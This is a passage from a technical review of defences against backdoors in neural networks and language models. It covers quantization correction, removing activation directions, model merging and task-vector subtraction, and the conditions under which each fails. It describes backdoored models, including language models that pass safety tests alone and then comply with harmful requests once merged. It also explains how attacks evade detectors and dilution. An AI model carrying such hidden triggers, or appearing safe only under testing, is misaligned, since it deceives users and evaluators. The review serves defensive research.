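Suppose the quantization levels are whole numbers and α = 0.5. A weight of 2.4 rounds to 2, so δ is −0.4 and the corrected weight is 2.6, which rounds to 3. A weight of 2.1 becomes 2.15 and still rounds to 2. If the levels stay the same, the correction changes only quantized weights that were nearly halfway between two levels. Random noise can also push such weights across the midpoint, but QVec always moves them toward it.

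For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, QVec reduced the ASR of two attacks from about 98% to 0.5% or less, and clean accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.4 points. QVec was less reliable with 4-bit weights. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, QVec left an ASR of 9% to 18%, while LAC, a defence that corrects activations during quantization, left about 5% for one attack and 1% for the other.

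The group also tested the language model Gemma-2B with a backdoor that inserted a chosen keyword into its answers. With 8-bit weights, QVec reduced the keyword's frequency from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same as at full precision. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a point. With one 4-bit format, the frequency fell just as far, but the MMLU score dropped from 38.9% to 31.9%. In another 4-bit format, random noise worked better than QVec against an attack that made the model refuse ordinary requests. The refusal rate was 3.7% with random noise and 10.3% with QVec.

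QVec picks the α with the lowest ASR among those that preserve enough accuracy. Measuring ASR requires triggered inputs, which a real defender usually doesn't have. The method also does nothing about ordinary backdoors, which already work at full precision.

### Removing a direction from a language model's activations

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) estimates the backdoor as a direction in a language model's activations, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that direction. The method, NEEDLE, requires no training, but the defender has to know the trigger.

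For each layer, the defender averages the activations over answers to triggered prompts and over answers to ordinary ones. The difference between the averages, after removing the part that lies along the ordinary average, gives the backdoor direction b, scaled to length 1. If W is a matrix that writes a layer's output, the simplest edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

This makes bᵀW′ zero, so the matrix can no longer write anything along b.

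Kim and colleagues found that this edit also made a backdoored Qwen3-4B model give more harmful answers. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that lead the model to refuse harmful requests. As in the two-dimensional example, the removed direction contained part of something the model needed.

Protecting a single refusal direction was not enough, because most of the overlap lay outside it. NEEDLE therefore protects four. If the columns of R are these four directions, the defender takes the part of b at right angles to all of them, u = b − RRᵀb, and computes

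W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The matrix's output again has no component along b, and its components along the four refusal directions are unchanged. But the edit is larger. If the projection of the unit vector b onto the span of the refusal directions has length 0.8, then u has length 0.6, and the change to W is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as large as in the simple edit.

The defender edits the layers in order, from layer 12 to layer 34 in the paper's setup. Edits to earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, so after editing each layer the defender measures the activations again and makes a small correction to keep the refusal signals close to their original values. Across several model families and attacks, NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, with 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. It also changed the models' output on ordinary prompts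 the least.

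## Conditions under which merging and subtraction fail

Merging and subtraction remove a backdoor only if it is in the right part of the weights and is weak enough to be diluted or cancelled. Some of these conditions can fail by accident, and attackers have learned to violate others deliberately.

### A backdoor in the shared base

Averaging keeps whatever all the models have in common, so the backdoor must not be in the pretrained weights they share. Let W₀ be a clean pretrained model and b a backdoor that somebody added before publishing it, so that everyone starts from W_pre = W₀ + b. If fine-tuning adds τᵢ to model i, the average of n models is

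(1/n) Σ (W_pre + τᵢ) = W₀ + b + (1/n) Σ τᵢ

Averaging n models fine-tuned from the same backdoored base shrinks each model's fine-tuning change to 1/n of its size, but the base's backdoor stays at full strength however many models the defender adds. A similar problem occurs when the models learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data.

Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor slightly. If each τᵢ includes a component −rᵢb, averaging leaves (1 − r̄)b, where r̄ is the mean of the rᵢ, so the merged model retains about as much of the backdoor as a typical partner.

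Task vectors don't reveal such a backdoor either. Model i's task vector is (W_pre + τᵢ) − W_pre = τᵢ, so the backdoor b in W_pre cancels out, and subtracting the vector leaves b in place. Module switching has the same weakness. In their two-layer analysis, Li and colleagues place the backdoor entirely in the fine-tuning changes, but if the shared W₁ and W₂ are already poisoned, every switched model keeps the backdoor. TBAR should be less exposed, because it finds the trigger's vector by training the suspect model further instead of measuring from the pretrained weights.

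The RIPPLEs test by Arora and colleagues comes closest to the case where all the merged models start from the same poisoned weights, but its merge partners did not share those weights. A direct test would fine-tune every partner from the poisoned copy and then average them.

Results for single models suggest that each partner would keep the backdoor. Luong and Chen's poisoned models often kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on clean data, especially with LoRA. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) examines a backdoor that lets the publisher of a language model recover the data that others use to fine-tune it. The recovered data matched the originals more closely as fine-tuning increased from 1 epoch to 10. The paper rules out merging as a defence because these users lack the clean dataset or clean model that merging would require.

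The inherent triggers that Pawlak and colleagues describe work even without a planted backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues tested the BadMerging triggers on merged CLIP models that contained no backdoored model, the attack success rate was still 96.4% on CIFAR-100 and 61.1% on cars. Leaving out the attacker's model would therefore not have stopped the triggers.

Merging in a clean model trained on the attacked task helped much more. A CIFAR-100 model without the backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.45% on its own, and merging it with the five other models gave an ASR of 18.2%.

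### Backdoors that survive dilution

Averaging also relies on making the backdoor too weak to change a prediction. If the full backdoor adds g points to the attacker's class, merging multiplies that by λ, and the true class would otherwise lead by m points, the true class wins only when

λg < m

When λ = 1/n, disabling a backdoor with a very large g requires merging many models. If m is negative, the trigger works even at λ = 0, so no amount of dilution can disable it. In the merges of clean CLIP models, the trigger already worked on most images without any backdoored model.

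When Zhang and colleagues merged six CLIP models, four earlier attacks had success rates of at most 28.3%. BadMerging's success rate was at least 96.7% when it targeted the attacker's own task and at least 89.2% when it targeted the cars task, which another contributor had supplied. With task arithmetic, the merged model's clean accuracy was 76.4% with the attack and 76.5% without it.

The ASR was still 92.5% in a merge of eight tasks, but this is weak evidence about dilution, because task arithmetic gave every vector a weight of 0.3 regardless of how many were merged. Zhang and colleagues report ASRs above 90% when models for one task were truly averaged. But in Pawlak and colleagues' ten-model merges, the ASR was lower even before they subtracted anything, especially on CIFAR-100. Merging with enough other models can therefore weaken even this attack, though not reliably.

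The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried did poorly. The detectors Neural Cleanse and MM-BD flagged none of the eight backdoored models. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that matter little for clean inputs, lowered the ASR by at most about 11 points, even after clean accuracy fell below 50%. A filter for suspicious images, set to reject a tenth of clean images, missed 43.5% of triggered ones on average. The later LFPM repair did far better.

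In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that backdoors can survive merging in language models too. They merged a backdoored Llama-3-8B model with two clean ones, using four merging methods, and measured attack success rates between 91.8% and 100%. The same merges reduced the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor from 100% to zero. The table shows how defences performed on the merged model across three classification tasks.

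| Defence | ASR | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing each input with GPT-3.5 | 38–45% | −0.4 to −1.8 points |
| CleanGen, attacker's output is a fixed word | 0% | −9 to −28 points |
| CleanGen, attacker's output is a wrong label | 70–72% | −5 to −23 points |
| Fine-tuning on 300 clean examples | 100% | −0.6 to +0.4 points |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 100% | −2.8 to +0.8 points |

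CleanGen compares the model's output with a reference model's and replaces suspicious words. It stopped the fixed word completely, but it damaged ordinary answers enough that it would be hard to use. Fine-tuning, the repair that takes the least compute for many ordinary backdoors, had no effect.

### When subtraction adds a backdoor

Suppose a downloaded task vector is s + c, where s is the advertised skill and c is a hidden change. Adding the vector adds c, and subtracting it adds −c, so subtraction is safe only if −c is harmless.

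Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, built task vectors that backdoor a model whether the user adds or subtracts them. They tested nine kinds of trigger on five image datasets, and the attack success rate after subtraction was above 93% in 42 of the 45 combinations.

Many of these figures may overstate the effect of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after subtraction was close to 10%, which is what a model would score by giving every image the same label. On SVHN, it was 19.6% for six of the nine triggers, which is the share of the digit 1 in the test set. If a model gave every image the attacker's target label, the ASR would be 100% even without a trigger. Low accuracy is expected, since subtracting a task vector is meant to make a model forget the task, but the ASR then needs to be compared with how often the model picks the target class on untriggered images.

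The backdoor also persisted under more realistic conditions. Its attack success rate stayed high when the receiving model had already learned another task, and was between 92% and 95% after fine-tuning on clean data. But it fell sharply in most configurations when the model contained seven ordinary tasks, so dilution works against these vectors too. Hsu and colleagues tried two defences designed for backdoors in task arithmetic and judged that both failed, mainly because they severely reduced clean accuracy.

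The risk is greatest for someone who subtracts a vector supplied by an untrusted source. Defenders using TBAR or IBVS compute their own vectors, so an attacker would have to influence that computation.

### Models that are safe until somebody merges them

Testing each model separately and merging only those that pass isn't enough to keep backdoors out of the merged model. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes language models that refused every harmful test request before merging, with or without the trigger. When these were merged with one or two ordinary models, the merged models complied with 86% to 96% of triggered requests.

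Those figures count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the range was 72% to 86%.

The group describes the weakness geometrically. Let Ω be the set of weights at which a model refuses triggered harmful requests, and let ν be the shift that merging adds to the attacker's model θ. The defender assumes that if θ is in Ω, then θ + ν is too. If θ is in Ω but θ + ν is not, the straight line between them crosses the edge of Ω, so θ is within ‖ν‖ of that edge. A model farther inside would stay in Ω after any merge with a shift of that length, but a defender without the trigger cannot directly measure the distance.

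Merging more models does not stop the backdoor unless the attacker's task vector also gets a smaller coefficient. With a coefficient of 1 for every task vector, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and 96% for merges of two to seven models. The ASR reached zero only when the models were averaged, which gives each of the n task vectors a coefficient of 1/n. A small coefficient moves the attacker's contribution back towards the pretrained weights, where the backdoor has little effect.

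Chen and colleagues also tested repairs before and after merging, using a model based on Qwen-3.5-9B and one coding model as its merging partner. The table shows the merged model's attack success rate (ASR), and the first column covers three merging methods.

| Repair | Before merging, all three methods | After task arithmetic | After TIES | After DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95–96% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
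| Pruning 10% of weights | 0% | 25.0% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 refusals | 94–95% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| CROW | 0% | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

Pruning and CROW worked best when applied to the suspect model before merging, while fine-tuning worked better after merging. Fine-tuning the suspect model on its own activated the backdoor, raising its attack success rate from zero to 95.8%. Gentler fine-tuning of a Llama-based version, on 1,000 ordinary instructions, did not activate it. Storing that version's weights with 8 bits did, but it also made the model comply with 72.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which a tester would notice.

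Testing the merged model is more informative than testing its parts. BEAT, a detector that examines incoming requests, scored 50% to 57% at separating triggered from ordinary harmful requests when it ran on the attacker's models alone, and 94% to 100% when it ran on the merged models (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). However, BEAT recognises triggered requests as they arrive, so a high score doesn't mean it could certify that a model has no backdoor before anyone has used the trigger.

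Ordinary tests could make the attacker's model look beneficial. Adding it to a merge of a base, a coding and a multilingual model raised the merge's safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%, but lowered its coding score by 6.7 points.

### Choosing a setting without seeing the ASR

Every method requires the defender to choose a number, such as the position t on a path, a merge coefficient or a subtraction scale. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because two repairs can have almost the same accuracy and very different ASRs. When Arora and colleagues merged a BadNet model with one clean model, clean accuracy was 93.0% and the ASR was 59.3%, while a merge of five backdoored models had 92.9% accuracy and an ASR of 17.3%. The failures of path repair on PreAct-ResNet18 also did not show up in clean accuracy.

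Tuning for accuracy can also preserve or strengthen a backdoor. As Yuan and colleagues increased the weight of the attacker's model in a merge, its attack success rate (ASR) rose along with accuracy on its advertised task. At very low weights the ASR was low, but accuracy on that task was close to chance. A user who tuned the weight for that task would have strengthened the backdoor. In subtraction, accuracy is often highest when nothing is subtracted, which leaves the backdoor in place.

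One alternative, used in TBAR, is for the defender to set a limit on how much accuracy to lose and change the weights as far as that limit allows. The backdoor may still be there when the limit is reached, and a clean model loses accuracy without any benefit.

A merged model's confidence on unlabelled data is a poor substitute for its ASR. Some merging methods, such as AdaMerging, choose their coefficients to increase this confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AdaMerging raised average accuracy from 76.4% with task arithmetic to 82.8%, but BadMerging's ASR also rose, from 98.1% to 99.5%. Yang and colleagues say that the masks in DAM balance performance and safety, but DAM is also optimised for confident predictions and left one backdoor largely intact.

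Equal weights have a better justification when any of the models might be backdoored. *BadJudge* merged two poisoned models at α = 0.5 and calls this value Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither backdoor could be weakened without strengthening the other. Under simple dilution, every α between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal. A stronger argument for 0.5 is that it minimises the larger of the two weights. If model i has weight λᵢ and a backdoor of strength gᵢ, the largest λᵢgᵢ is minimised when the weights are proportional to 1/gᵢ. Equal weights are therefore best only if the backdoors are equally strong, which they may not be if one model trained for much longer than the others.

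A defender could also choose the setting using a stand-in for the real trigger, as TBAR does with a reconstructed one. This fails when the trigger can't be reconstructed, as with BadCLIP. It would be simpler to plant a known backdoor and tune the merge until it disappears, but the resulting setting might not remove a different backdoor. In the same merge of six CLIP models, BadNets had an ASR of 5.0% and BadMerging 98.1%. Abdelraheem and colleagues similarly expect a trigger vector to transfer between models only when both the type of backdoor and the trigger match.

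A different kind of check compares a fine-tuned language model's weights with those of its base. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the difference into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method put a word naming the backdoor in the top ten. A defender could use the method to decide which models need repair, and perhaps run it again on the repaired models.

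Comparing a model with its base cannot replace measuring the attack success rate (ASR). In Petrowitsch and colleagues' results, reordering the model's hidden neurons or restricting which layers the attacker trained hid the backdoor from weight-based methods. Comparing outputs and activations still revealed it in those cases but could fail when the attacker took a different precaution, so the results favour using both kinds of comparison. Neither would reveal a backdoor already present in the base, since the defender uses the base as the reference.

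### Assumptions and possible checks

| Assumption | Methods affected | Evidence | What a defender can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor is common to all the models | Averaging, module switching, subtraction of task vectors | Backdoors in base models survived fine-tuning; a merge in which all partners share a poisoned base is untested here | Where the base and partners came from; whether the base matches the developer's original files |
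| Merging makes the backdoor too weak to work | Averaging and other merges | ASR of at least 89% for BadMerging in six-task merges and 92% for Merge Hijacking on Llama-3-8B | The weight of each model and the size of its task vector; whether a clean partner knows the same task |
| Subtracting a vector adds no backdoor | Subtraction of downloaded vectors | ASR above 93% in 42 of 45 BadTV tests, though some models may have collapsed to one label | Who computed the vector; how often the result predicts each class |
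| A model that is safe alone stays safe in a merge | All merging | ASR of 0% alone and 86–96% after merging | The merged model as well as its parts; the effect of pruning or CROW before merging |
| Clean accuracy identifies a good setting | Path repair, merging, subtraction | 93.0% and 92.9% accuracy with ASRs of 59.3% and 17.3% | Results at several settings with reconstructed triggers and more than one detector |
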